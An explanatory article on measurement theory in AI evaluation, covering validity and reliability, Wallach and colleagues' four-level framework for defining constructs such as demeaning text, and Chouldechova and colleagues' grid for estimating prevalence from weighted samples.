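# Measurement theory in AI evaluation: validity, definitions and shared standards

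## What measurement theory is and why AI researchers turned to it

Measurement theory is the study of how people assign numbers to properties and when those numbers justify claims about the properties. Psychologists, education researchers and political scientists developed much of it because many of the things they study, such as intelligence and political ideology, can't be observed directly. Evaluating an artificial intelligence (AI) system involves a similar inference. Evaluators give the system tasks, score its behaviour, and use the score to draw conclusions about its reasoning, safety or usefulness. Since about 2021, a growing number of AI researchers have used tools from the social sciences to examine that last step.

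An example shows why the step needs examining. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items together with a scoring rule. It has 2,500 very hard questions from dozens of academic subjects, each with one known answer that a computer can check. Suppose an AI model answers 75% of the questions correctly. One person might conclude that the model is very good at answering difficult academic questions with definite answers, and another that it reasons like an expert.

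The modest conclusion is fairly safe. It requires that the questions resemble others of their kind, that the marking is right, and that the model had not already seen the answers. Phan and colleagues keep a private set of questions because of that last risk. The sweeping conclusion about expert reasoning requires far more, and would lack support even if the 75% were exactly right. Expert reasoning includes deciding which problems are worth working on and coping with problems that have no agreed answer, and the benchmark leaves out both by design. Its makers also rejected any question that the language models of the time could answer, so the set partly reflects what older models got wrong.

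### The basic vocabulary

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) calls a directly observable property a criterion, such as accuracy on the questions in a linear algebra textbook. A construct is an abstract property that nobody can observe directly, such as mathematical reasoning or trustworthiness. A measurement instrument is a procedure that produces numbers, such as a benchmark, a survey or a set of instructions for human annotators, and a measurement is its result.

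Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation or use of a measurement. On this definition, which the American professional bodies for educational and psychological testing endorse, a benchmark is not valid or invalid once and for all. The same 75% can be valid evidence about exam questions and poor evidence about reasoning. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl made the point in 1955: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." (Some philosophers of measurement disagree, and hold that validity belongs to the test itself.)

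Reliability is a separate matter: how little a measurement varies when someone repeats it under the same conditions. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, explain it with a person's height. If *h* is the true height, the *n*th reading is

*ĥₙ = h + εₙ*

where *εₙ* is the error in that reading. If the errors average out to zero, the mean of many readings approaches *h*, and the less the errors vary, the more reliable the ruler. Now suppose that the first two centimetres of the ruler have broken off. Every reading becomes *h* + 2 + *εₙ*. A thousand repetitions will average away *εₙ* and leave the two centimetres untouched. Jacobs and Wallach accordingly liken reliability to statistical precision, and validity to freedom from statistical bias.

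A better ruler would reveal a two-centimetre error in a height measurement, but no such reference exists for a construct, so researchers have to argue for validity from several kinds of indirect evidence. Reliability is easier to check, and failures are often obvious. Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York schoolteacher with 26 years' experience whom a statistical model of teacher effectiveness scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next.

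### Reliable without being valid

The reverse failure is harder to notice because the numbers look orderly. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) presents a personality-style questionnaire for large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Its items cover behaviour specific to LLMs, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered all 300 items 30 times. The answers grouped into five scales, which were excellent by the usual checks. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the items in a scale move together and has a maximum of 1, was at least .930 for every scale. Scores from different runs correlated at .965 or more.

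Contreras then compared what the models reported about themselves with what they did. The models answered open-ended prompts, and 151 people rated a sample of the answers on the same five traits. The average correlation between self-report and human rating was .09, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Noise in the human ratings cannot explain this low figure, since it would still have allowed correlations of between .55 and .78. For guardedness, the trait on which the human ratings were most reliable, the correlation was −.14. The correlation for verbosity was higher, at .40, but with only 25 models the uncertainty around any single trait is wide, and the interval for verbosity includes zero. The data do rule out a strong relation on average, which a developer could not have learned from the alphas alone.

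A second case concerns judges, the people or programs that decide whether an output counts as a success. Developers now often use a language model as the judge, having it read two answers and pick the better one. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 such judges. One of them, Qwen 3 8B, scored 0.992 out of 1 for agreement with itself on repeated trials. But when it was given each pair of answers in both orders, it picked the answer in one position about 69% of the time, whereas an unbiased judge would have picked each position equally often. A judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable but useless. The researchers ran every judge at the setting that removes most randomness from a model's output, which probably made high repeatability easy to obtain.

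Reliability also depends on how a model is used. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compares models accessed through an API, which programmers use, with the same products in an ordinary chat window. On WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, test–retest reliability for GPT 5.4 Think was 95.9% through the API and 77.5% in the chat window. The gap was usually much smaller, and on one benchmark Claude Haiku was slightly more reliable in the chat window.

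### Kinds of evidence for validity

Researchers distinguish different kinds of evidence for validity. The table draws mainly on Jacobs and Wallach, on Salaudeen and colleagues, and on *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025), whose running example is measuring text that demeans social groups.

| Kind of validity | What the evidence should show | An example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Face | The measurement looks plausible to an informed person | A colleague notices that a measure of demeaning text overlooks common slurs |
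| Content | The items cover the relevant parts of the construct, and only those | Olympiad problems cover contest mathematics but omit common-sense reasoning |
| Structural | The way item scores combine matches the way the parts of the construct fit together | A single "safety" total is suspect if refusing dangerous requests and protecting privacy vary independently |
| Convergent | Scores agree with other measures of the same construct | Models that do well on one mathematics benchmark do well on another |
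| Discriminant | Scores do not track constructs that ought to be distinct | Mathematics scores follow each other more closely than they follow geography scores |
| Criterion: concurrent | Scores agree with an accepted standard applied at the same time | A science benchmark ranks models as a real graduate examination does |
| Criterion: predictive | Scores forecast a separate outcome | A coding score predicts how many of a model's software fixes engineers later accept |
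| Hypothesis | Scores bear out something already known about the construct | A measure of demeaning text runs higher in outputs that drew user complaints |
| External | The result holds in other settings, populations or periods | A score obtained through an API also holds in the chat window |
| Consequential | The effects of using the scores are acceptable | Prizing Olympiad scores does not starve research on other kinds of reasoning |

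Face validity is the weakest of these kinds. In 1947 the psychologist Charles Mosier remarked that it mostly gratifies the ego of the test's builder. Jacobs and Wallach still treat it as a precondition, reasoning that numbers that look absurd are unlikely to pass any other check. They also insist that validity is a matter of degree, so the table is not a pass-or-fail checklist.

Convergent and discriminant evidence are of little use without each other. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains why using two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. If both measure mathematical reasoning, models' scores on the two should correlate. But if MATH scores correlate just as well with scores on history trivia, the agreement between the two mathematics benchmarks is evidence of a general ability to do well on benchmarks, not of mathematical reasoning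 in particular.

Agreement with another measure can also mislead when nobody has validated the other measure. Contreras's questionnaire provides an example. On responsiveness, roughly how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, self-reports correlated .53 with the ratings of LLM judges but only .18 with those of humans. A team that checked against LLM judges alone would have thought the scale well supported. (This difference rests on a single test at *p* = .04, so it is a warning more than a finding.)

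Researchers do not all use these names in the same way. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) uses "concurrent validity" for agreement between two independently built benchmarks of the same ability, which most of the other works here would call convergent validity. Jacobs and Wallach put nearly everything in the table under construct validity, which is whether a measurement captures the construct it is supposed to capture. Salaudeen and colleagues use that term only for the structural, convergent and discriminant kinds. Tests of different kinds of validity can also give conflicting results. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that structural and predictive tests disagree about economic benchmarks for the most advanced models.

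### How the ideas entered machine learning

Machine learning already had statistical rules for trustworthy scores. Test items should be a representative sample, there should be enough of them, and the system should not have trained on them. These rules work well when the claim is about more items of the same sort, but they help little when it is about "understanding" or "fairness". *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) was an early call for benchmarks of general intelligence to also establish validity, by showing statistically that success on them goes with success on a range of real-world tasks.

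In March 2021 Jacobs and Wallach brought the wider theory to computer science, through the debate over fairness. They argue that many harms from automated systems arise from the gap between a construct and the observable quantity used in its place. One of their examples comes from American healthcare, where statistical models select patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex health problems. The aim is to choose the patients who would benefit most. Nobody can observe future benefit, so the designers assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. Needs are hard to observe too, so many of the models used the cost of care instead, and predicted each patient's future costs from past ones.

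The problem lies in using costs to measure needs. A patient's past costs depend on how ill they were, but also on how easily they could get treatment. In a 2019 study that Jacobs and Wallach reinterpret, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black and white patients with comparable past needs had had very different costs, and that only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black. In the table's terms, content validity failed because costs reflect access to care as well as health. Discriminant validity failed because the scores tracked race in a way that need would not. Predictive validity suffered because patients with the same predicted cost were not equally healthy, and the consequence was to widen existing disparities. The usual machine-learning check, which tests how accurately a model predicts costs, would have caught none of this, because a model could predict costs perfectly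 and still pass over the sicker patient.

Jacobs and Wallach then turn to fairness itself and the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending. Journalists led by Julia Angwin showed in 2016 that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Both claims can be true. Suppose 50 of the 100 people in one group will reoffend, and 20 of the 100 in another. A tool flags 80% of the reoffenders in each group, and 80% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. In the first group it flags 50 people, 10 of them wrongly, which is 20% of the 50 who will not reoffend. In the second it flags 20 people, 4 of them wrongly, which is 5% of the 80 who will not reoffend. Several mathematicians and computer scientists proved that when reoffending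 rates differ between groups, a tool like COMPAS cannot satisfy both standards.

Jacobs and Wallach see this as a disagreement about what fairness means, and therefore about values, whereas much of the literature treated it as a choice between formulas. They argue that the mathematics hides this disagreement from the people the tool affects. Their view seems right but incomplete, because there are ordinary measurement faults too. COMPAS counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and arrests are a poor record of crimes under either idea of fairness. The claim that measurement theory could have prevented such harms is less well supported. Other people had already exposed every case in the paper, so it shows that the categories organise known failures well, but not how often they would reveal new ones.

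Later in 2021, Raji, Bender and colleagues criticized the field's most famous benchmarks in the same way in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. The title refers to a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that supposedly holds everything in the world. He finds a Carrot Room, a Tall Hall and, at the end, a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. They write that shared benchmarks in the 1980s served narrow practical tasks such as speech recognition, and were judged only on whether their data resembled the task. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of English-language exercises, later came to stand for visual recognition and language understanding in general.

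Most of their evidence concerns content validity. GLUE's makers collected 30 proposals in an informal survey of colleagues, then narrowed them to eight or nine tasks, largely on practical grounds such as licensing and file formats. The benchmark did not properly test negation or how context shapes meaning. ImageNet took its categories from an existing English dictionary database. In its 2011 version, 45% of the images came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India. Even so, claims about what benchmarks showed grew broader, and in January 2021 Microsoft described a model's score on SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, as "an important milestone toward general AI".

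Raji and colleagues conclude that no dataset can measure general ability, and that adding more tasks to a benchmark will not help. They recommend benchmarks for specific, well-described tasks, with audits, error analysis and other methods for broader questions. Their criticism of GLUE and ImageNet is convincing, but their general conclusion is perhaps too strong. Every examination is finite, and a finite sample can support a claim about something larger if the sampling is good. Benchmarks have also had some predictive value. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that training methods which raise scores across several benchmarks tend to help on new tasks too. But nobody had defined what "language understanding" covers, so nobody could judge whether a benchmark sampled it well. An explicit definition is needed before anyone writes a test item. Wallach and colleagues start there, with a four-level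 scheme adapted from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier.

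## Four levels from idea to number: Wallach et al.

Political scientists have long needed such definitions because they score countries on democracy but disagree about what democracy is. Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, consider a researcher who gives Mexico 5 out of 10 for the period before 2000, when one party dominated its politics. A colleague who thinks the score is wrong may accept his definition of democracy but think he applied it badly to Mexico. Or she may reject the definition, perhaps because it covers elections and ignores economic equality. More evidence about Mexican elections could settle the first objection but not the second.

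Adcock and Collier separate the two complaints by dividing the route from idea to number into four levels. (They write "concept" where psychologists write "construct".) Wallach and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft Research, adapted the scheme for generative AI. They presented a first version at a workshop in 2024 and a fuller one at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025.

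| Level | Name in Adcock and Collier | Name in Wallach and colleagues | Measuring democracy | Measuring demeaning text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Background concept | Background concept | Everything people mean by "democracy" | Everything people mean by demeaning a social group |
| 2 | Systematized concept | Systematized concept | Competitive elections with universal suffrage | The number of times certain linguistic patterns target certain groups |
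| 3 | Indicators | Measurement instruments | Rules for turning a country's records into a score | Annotators, their guidelines and a rule for adding up |
| 4 | Scores | Measurements | Mexico: 5 | One output: 2 |

Three processes connect the four levels in the table, from top to bottom. Systematization narrows the background concept to an explicit definition, operationalization turns the definition into a working procedure, and application uses the procedure to produce numbers. Researchers also move back up, revising the procedure or the definition when the numbers look wrong. Wallach and colleagues use the term "interrogation" for the checks that prompt these revisions.

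Studies of democracy provide examples of movement in both directions. Several prominent scholars included universal suffrage in their definitions but considered only men's right to vote when they scored countries, so the mistake arose in moving down from definition to scores. In other cases, the scores revealed a problem with the definition. Some Central and South American countries held fairly free elections while their armies kept control of parts of government. Definitions based on elections gave these countries high scores, which seemed wrong, so many scholars added a requirement that the elected government have real power to rule. Adcock and Collier call this a "friendly amendment" because it captures the original idea better.

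Besides changing Adcock and Collier's labels, Wallach and colleagues extend validity to the definition itself. For Adcock and Collier, validity is about whether scores reflect the chosen definition. They treat the choice of definition as important but separate, because a score cannot be right or wrong relative to a word with several competing meanings. In Wallach and colleagues' usage, the complaint that a definition omits something important becomes evidence against validity. The older usage is tidier, but a company that defines the harms its own product might cause has an interest in the result, and it would be odd to call its measurements valid without examining its definition. The practical difference is modest, since Wallach and colleagues still distinguish debates about whether the definition is right (conceptual) from debates about whether the instrument fits the definition (operational).

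### Choosing what to count

For demeaning text in the outputs of an LLM-based system, the background concept covers every social group and every view of what "demeaning" means, so the evaluators have to choose which groups and which definition to use. They might start with women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They might then adopt a definition from the researcher Su Lin Blodgett, under which text is demeaning if it makes dehumanizing or offensive associations, or otherwise threatens people's sense of security or dignity.

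Two careful readers could apply Blodgett's definition to the same output and disagree about whether it threatens anyone's dignity, so a systematized concept has to connect the idea to something observable. Here, that means linguistic patterns such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease. Wallach and colleagues take these patterns from work later published as *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025). Speech act theory, a branch of linguistics, studies what people do by saying things, such as promising or insulting.

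Corvi and colleagues list 20 patterns of demeaning text and separate them from patterns that stereotype a group or erase it, for instance by denying that it exists. They define a stereotype as treating some characteristic as necessary for being a genuine member of the group, whereas demeaning text disempowers the group without setting such a condition. "Members of this group should be modest" would be a stereotype, and "members of this group are riddled with disease" would be demeaning. The distinction is explicit enough that an evaluator could dispute where the line falls.

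The last step is to define the indicators. In Adcock and Collier an indicator is the measuring procedure itself. In Wallach and colleagues it is a variable inside the definition, and here there is one for each pattern. If *xⱼ* is the number of times pattern *j* occurs in an output, and there are *K* patterns, the extent of demeaning text in that output is

*d = x₁ + x₂ + … + x_K*

An output that compares older workers to worn-out machinery and then to babies contains each of two patterns once, so *d* = 2. The evaluators add up the values of *d* to get a total for a set of outputs.

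Wallach and colleagues treat this addition as straightforward. The arithmetic is simple, but it implies a rather strong claim about demeaning text. Without weights, a slur counts as much as a patronizing compliment. One output with 50 insults adds as much to the total as 50 outputs with one insult each, though far more users might see an insult in the second case. A long answer can also score higher than a short one because it has more room for the patterns. Evaluators may have good reasons to accept these consequences, but they need to give those reasons. Wallach and colleagues put such questions under structural validity.

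It is less clear how detailed a systematized concept should be. Adcock and Collier warn that a one-sentence definition is not enough, and want an account of the concept's parts and how it relates to neighbouring concepts. The list in Corvi and colleagues comes close to that standard. But *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) finds little guidance for anyone starting from scratch on what the components should be, whom to involve or when to stop.

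### From the definition to the numbers

In operationalization, the evaluators first decide who will count the patterns. Sociolinguists have practice in recognising them, and members of the three groups may notice things that outsiders miss. Crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, are probably the cheapest option but may need more training. All annotators need guidelines that define each pattern, give examples and counterexamples, and explain how it might appear in different contexts. The evaluators must also train the annotators, run pilot studies to find ambiguities, and write the procedure that adds up the counts.

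The choice of annotators can raise new questions about the definition. Suppose that women among the annotators mark an output as demeaning although it contains none of the listed patterns. Either these annotators have misapplied the guidelines or the list is incomplete. The evaluators can't tell which from the counts, so they have to go back to the definition and decide.

Wallach and colleagues also expect cost and feasibility to force changes to the definition, and *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025) cites several empirical studies in which evaluators needed multiple rounds to reconcile their criteria with what they saw in particular outputs. Defining and building are therefore different kinds of decision, though a team may well make both on the same afternoon. The team does need to record which is which, because if engineers drop a pattern that annotators find too slow to mark, they change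 what the number means.

To apply the instrument, evaluators need a set of outputs to annotate, and they have to decide which population those outputs should represent, such as answers given in ordinary use or answers provoked by hostile users. The four levels don't cover this decision because they come from political science, where the cases have often been fixed in advance.

### Finding the fault

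When a validity check turns up a problem, the evaluators have to work out whether the definition or the instrument is responsible.

Some problems come to light through careful reading. Missing slurs would be a fault in the definition, whereas scoring that ignores differences in annotators' expertise would be a fault in the instrument. People with disabilities might point out that the definition misses the habit of calling them "inspirational". An outside audit might find a bug that leaves one pattern out of the total. (The published list in Corvi and colleagues includes both slurs and flattering simplifications, so an evaluator who used all of it would have avoided the two omissions.)

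Comparing sets of numbers can reveal other faults. The most informative comparison is with a second instrument built on the same definition, such as a program trained to find the same patterns (a classifier). If the annotators and the classifier disagree, at least one of them is not applying the definition correctly. A comparison with a measure of stereotyping text is harder to interpret, because a difference could come from either instrument or from the definitions.

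The evaluators should also compare their counts with measures of hostile or negative text. Demeaning text is often hostile, so the two should correlate somewhat. A near-perfect correlation would suggest that the evaluators had measured hostility rather than demeaning text, but no correlation would also be suspicious. In particular, they could check outputs that are hostile but demean no group, where the count should be close to zero.

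A second instrument helps again if outputs that draw user complaints score no higher than others. The evaluators can repeat the comparison using the classifier's scores. If those scores track complaints, the annotation is probably at fault, and if they don't, the definition becomes suspect. However, a classifier trained on the annotators' own labels would copy their mistakes, so its agreement with them would prove little. The test also assumes that complaints are a decent record of what upset people. Adcock and Collier raise this difficulty about all tests of this kind, which assume that someone has measured the other variable well.

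For predictive validity, Wallach and colleagues suggest testing whether the count for an output predicts if the user's prompt mentioned one of the three groups. This seems a weak check, because a program that only counted the groups' names in the outputs would probably pass it easily, even though it wouldn't measure whether the text was demeaning.

Consequential validity covers the effects of defining the concept, annotating the text and using the measurements. Members of the chosen groups may feel excluded if nobody consulted them about the definition, and groups left off the list may get less protection. Annotators may burn out from reading distressing material, perhaps for poor pay. Even accurate measurements can do harm. If a company uses them to suppress demeaning text, it may block answers to disabled users who want help writing about their own experience of abuse.

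Wallach and colleagues set no threshold for how much evidence is enough, and they admit that this is one of the trickiest parts of the process. They ask for a higher standard when the stakes are high, and for new checks whenever someone uses an instrument in a new context. This is sensible advice, but two honest teams could still look at the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions.

### Letting non-engineers into the argument

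Every measurement of an abstract property includes some meanings and excludes others. When evaluators write no definition, they make those choices in the classifier's code or the annotators' instructions, where few people outside machine learning can examine them. More people can examine a written definition. A disability campaigner can see that a list of patterns lacks "inspirational" without understanding how a classifier works, and a policymaker can ask why the list of groups omits religious minorities. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) contrasts this with the usual practice, in which participants join at the end to rate outputs against criteria that others have set.

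Some direct evidence now suggests that the approach is workable. Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues (2026), in *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement*, held six workshops with 23 people to test Corvi and colleagues' definition of erasure. Participants wrote their own examples and debated borderline cases. They largely agreed with the definition but found unclear boundaries and gaps. The workshops involved no measurement instrument, so they support the claim that people can contribute to a conceptual debate without technical knowledge, but they don't show whether the resulting measurements would be any better.

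Consultation at this stage may also be relatively efficient. It takes time and depends heavily on context, so a company can't repeat it for every new version of a model. But Nguyen and colleagues argue that once people have helped settle a definition, an automated instrument can apply it to many versions. The participants' influence then depends on later decisions that they may never see, including what the engineers drop to save time.

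### What goes wrong without a definition

Wallach and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. Their clearest cases are StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two benchmarks for stereotyping in language models. StereoSet presents a context that mentions a group, followed by three continuations, of which one fits a stereotype, one contradicts it and one is meaningless. It has 16,995 items, according to the survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025). CrowS-Pairs uses pairs of sentences that differ mainly in the group they mention. A model that consistently prefers the stereotypical version scores as biased.

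Each benchmark had a general definition of a stereotype and relied on crowdworkers to apply it. The definitions did not settle whether a true generalization can be a stereotype, so one worker might count "most nurses are women" as a stereotype and another might not, and the benchmark would combine their judgments into one score. Favourable generalizations raise a similar problem. Corvi and colleagues count positive and neutral stereotypes as well as negative ones, so an instrument that detects only insults could do well on a narrow definition and badly on theirs.

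More checking does not remove this difficulty. *CrowS-Pairs* (2020) reports that crowdworkers approved 80% of a sample of its own examples and 62% of a sample from StereoSet, and concludes that CrowS-Pairs is substantially more reliable. The gap suggests that StereoSet contained more poor items, but approval by people who hold different ideas of a stereotype can't establish what either benchmark measures.

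Mathematical reasoning is a milder case. The MATH paper describes its benchmark in terms of problem-solving ability, and the FrontierMath paper in terms of what AI might contribute to mathematical research. Other evaluators look at whether each step is correct or how many steps are redundant. These choices can change which system looks better. Suppose system A gets 90 of 100 problems right but makes a faulty step in 30 of those 90, while system B gets 80 right with no faulty steps. By final answers, A scores higher, 90 to 80. If a solution counts only when every step is sound, B scores higher, 80 to 60. Wallach and colleagues acknowledge that most mathematics benchmarks do some light systematization, and the scores still show how many answers are correct. The missing definition becomes a problem when someone describes the score as a measure of reasoning. Wallach and colleagues cite evidence,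 for example, that some scores correlate with how often particular numbers appear in the training data, which should have nothing to do with reasoning.

Their third case is regurgitation, in which a system reproduces pieces of its training data word for word or nearly so. Evaluators have to decide how long a copied passage must be, whether a translation counts, and what to do when the training data is unavailable. A copied passage of 40 tokens, the words or parts of words that language models process, counts as regurgitation if the minimum is 30 but not if it is 50. Researchers also disagree about whether to count copying in any use of the system or only the data that an adversary could extract efficiently. Lawyers and regulators may cite the resulting rates in disputes over copyright and privacy, so the choice of cut-off can affect those disputes.

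### Objections and replies

Wallach and colleagues answer several objections they have heard in conversation. Many developers already test their instruments against labelled data, for instance by checking how often a classifier agrees with human labels, and wonder why that isn't enough. They reply that such a test covers only one narrow kind of validity. This is right for abstract properties, since labels can miss the concept just as healthcare costs missed patients' needs. But it doesn't apply to properties people can observe directly, such as whether a system's output contains a phone number. Accurate labels are then most of what a developer needs.

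Another objection is that AI evaluation isn't social science. Wallach and colleagues respond that generative AI performs subjective, human tasks and affects society, so measuring it is a new type of social science. That response works for demeaning text but seems forced for mathematics. Their own regurgitation example offers a better answer, because verbatim copying is largely technical and evaluators still need to define it before they can count it. The framework is useful when a property is abstract or contested, whether or not it is social. The argument also doesn't require evaluators to give AI systems tests designed for people, which Wallach and colleagues explicitly warn against doing naively.

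Some people say that current evaluations are flawed but work well enough, and that everyone uses them. Wallach et al. reply that "kind of" working is no longer enough when so many people rely on these systems, and that the field already wants standardized evaluations. This reply only partly succeeds, because standardization makes results easier to compare but a whole field can standardize on a poor test. The reply also includes no evidence that current tests lead to bad decisions.

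Better evidence came from Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, who interviewed 12 practitioners, most of them in industry. No public instrument, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs included, had more than one or two users among them. Seven said that unclear definitions, or definitions with no link to existing theory, had stopped them from using such tools. One had examined a dataset meant to reveal gender bias and found that many samples merely contained words about gender. These interviews undercut the claim that everyone uses the tests. They can't show how common the problem is, because the researchers sent cold emails to 73 people and secured one interview that way, and those who agreed to talk had probably had more trouble than most. (Wallach is also one of the paper's co-authors.)

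The objection that the framework takes too much work is the hardest to answer. Wallach and colleagues say that evaluators can use it without consulting social scientists, although consultation is wise when the stakes are high. They tell people who already think about their assumptions that writing them down shouldn't be much extra work. They concede that persuading the whole field will take a lot of work, but say that any improvement would. These replies don't include an estimate of the work involved. Their example requires a review of several academic literatures, trained annotators, pilot studies, an audit and preferably a second instrument, followed by new checks in each new context. Some of the practitioners whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed lacked the time even to look for existing tools, and several had little incentive to measure these harms.

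Wallach and colleagues also compare their separation of definition and instrument to the IBM System/360 of 1964, whose designers separated the computer's logical structure from its physical construction. The extra step might be worth the effort because many teams could then build instruments to the same definition. But an engineer can usually test whether a machine meets its specification, whereas deciding whether an annotator has recognised an insult takes judgement.

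Adcock and Collier accept that capturing every part of a concept can make a measure slow and costly to use. They suggest a more practical way to limit the expense, which is to check whether a proposed improvement changes the scores. When Pamela Paxton added women's suffrage to measures of democracy, the findings changed substantially, so the correction was worth making. An AI team could add slurs to its list of patterns, annotate a few hundred outputs again, and see whether its comparison between two systems changes. If it doesn't, the team may reasonably spend its money elsewhere, as long as it makes claims only about how the two systems compare.

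## Amounts, concepts, instances and populations: Chouldechova et al.

The four levels leave out the choice of population, so two teams can share a definition of stereotyping and still report very different rates for the same system if one samples ordinary conversations and the other samples attempts to provoke stereotyping. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, December 2024) extends the levels to the rest of the evaluation. It is a short paper, and all 14 of its authors also co-wrote the longer paper by Wallach and colleagues.

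Chouldechova et al. write every evaluation in the form "measure the [amount] of a [concept] in [instances] from a [population]". The amount is the summary the evaluators want, such as an average or a prevalence (the share of cases with some property). The concept is the property being measured. The instances are the individual cases the evaluators score, and the population is the full set of cases the result should describe.

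Their main example is ChatSearch, an imaginary search engine that answers in conversation. Its makers tried red teaming, in which testers deliberately provoke a system into behaving badly, and found that ChatSearch can stereotype or demean people. They now want to know how large the problem is. In the standard form, one task is to measure the prevalence of stereotyping in ChatSearch's responses to queries from typical user interactions. Red teaming can't measure this, because finding 50 bad responses shows only that they are possible.

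### The grid

Each of the four elements then goes through the three processes that Wallach and colleagues apply to the concept alone: systematization, operationalization and application. This produces a grid with a column for each element. A systematized amount is a "target parameter", and its operationalized form is a statistical estimator. The operationalized concept is a set of annotation procedures, and the operationalized population is a sampling design, the rule for choosing cases. The table shows one way to fill in the grid for ChatSearch, with invented details.

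| | Amount | Concept | Instances | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | How common it is | Everything people mean by stereotyping | ChatSearch responses | Typical use |
| Systematized | The share of responses with at least one stereotype | A definition listing the linguistic patterns that count | A response together with the query before it | All queries from US users in one month, except the company's own tests |
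| Operationalized | A weighted proportion | Guidelines, training and a rule for settling disagreements | A log record showing both texts without the user's name | Random draws from two groups of queries |
| Applied | A percentage with an interval | A yes or no for each response | The records that annotators read | The queries actually drawn |

Even the entry in the instances column can change the result. Suppose a user asks whether the members of some ethnic group are lazy and ChatSearch replies, "Yes, most of them are." An annotator who sees only the reply has no reason to flag it. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore treat the choice between a response alone and a response with its query as part of the measurement.

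The choice of population depends on why the team is measuring. Wallach and colleagues suggest typical use for a team that wants to know what an ordinary user will encounter, and adversarial use for a team that is building tools to prevent the behaviour. A team that samples from red teaming and reports the result as the rate in typical use will probably overestimate that rate by a lot.

Developers face this choice. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, a document about the model's safety, describes a standard test set of requests for forbidden content, on which OpenAI's recent models were close to perfect. It also describes a "more challenging" set of conversations "representative of production data". Being challenging and being representative can conflict. If a developer picks conversations because they are hard, the failure rate no longer estimates how often users encounter failures, even if every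 conversation is real.

Another problem is that an unreleased system has no typical use to sample. Wallach and colleagues point out that replaying queries people sent to an older product doesn't work well for conversations, because what a user types next depends on what the system has just said. Developers increasingly simulate users instead, and then need evidence that the simulated users behave like real ones.

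### From a sample to a population

Statisticians call the exact quantity that a study is trying to learn the estimand, which is the same thing as the target parameter in the grid. An estimator is a rule for approximating the estimand from a sample, and an estimate is the number that the rule produces. For ChatSearch, let *N* be the number of responses in the population, and let *yᵢ* be 1 if response *i* contains a stereotype and 0 if it doesn't. The estimand is

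*θ = (y₁ + y₂ + … + y_N) / N*

The team can't label every response, so it labels a sample. An estimator is biased if its estimates, averaged over all the samples the design could produce, differ from *θ*. Its variance is how much the estimates scatter from one sample to another. A larger sample reduces the variance but doesn't reduce bias from a badly chosen mix of cases.

An invented example shows how large the bias can be. Suppose that 95% of ChatSearch queries are ordinary and that 0.4% of the responses to them contain a stereotype. The other 5% of queries mention a social group, and for these the rate is 6%. The true prevalence is

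*0.95 × 0.4% + 0.05 × 6% = 0.38% + 0.30% = 0.68%*

The team worries that a random sample would include few queries about social groups, so it draws 2,000 responses from each kind of query. Suppose the annotators find stereotypes in 8 of the responses to ordinary queries and 120 of the responses to those about social groups, the counts expected from the true rates. If the team pools the responses, it reports 128 out of 4,000, or 3.2%, almost five times the true figure. The usual 95% interval runs from about 2.7% to 3.7% and excludes the true figure. With a hundred times as many responses, the interval would be ten times narrower but still centred on 3.2%.

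The remedy is to weight each group by its share of real use:

*θ̂ = 0.95 × (8 / 2,000) + 0.05 × (120 / 2,000) = 0.68%*

The standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is

*√(0.95² × 0.004 × 0.996 / 2,000 + 0.05² × 0.06 × 0.94 / 2,000) ≈ 0.14 percentage points*

and the 95% interval is about 0.41% to 0.95%. (A method for making such intervals should capture the true value in about 95% of repeated samples.) The team did not need to collect anything new. It only needed to know how often each kind of query occurs.

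The estimate depends heavily on that knowledge. If queries about social groups made up 10% of use rather than 5%, the true prevalence would be 0.96%, just outside the interval. The interval also assumes that the labels are correct. If annotators caught every real stereotype but wrongly marked 1 in 100 harmless responses as stereotypes, the expected estimate would be about 1.7%, more than double the true prevalence. When the behaviour is rare, a small error rate in labelling the concept can distort the estimate more than a modest sample size does.

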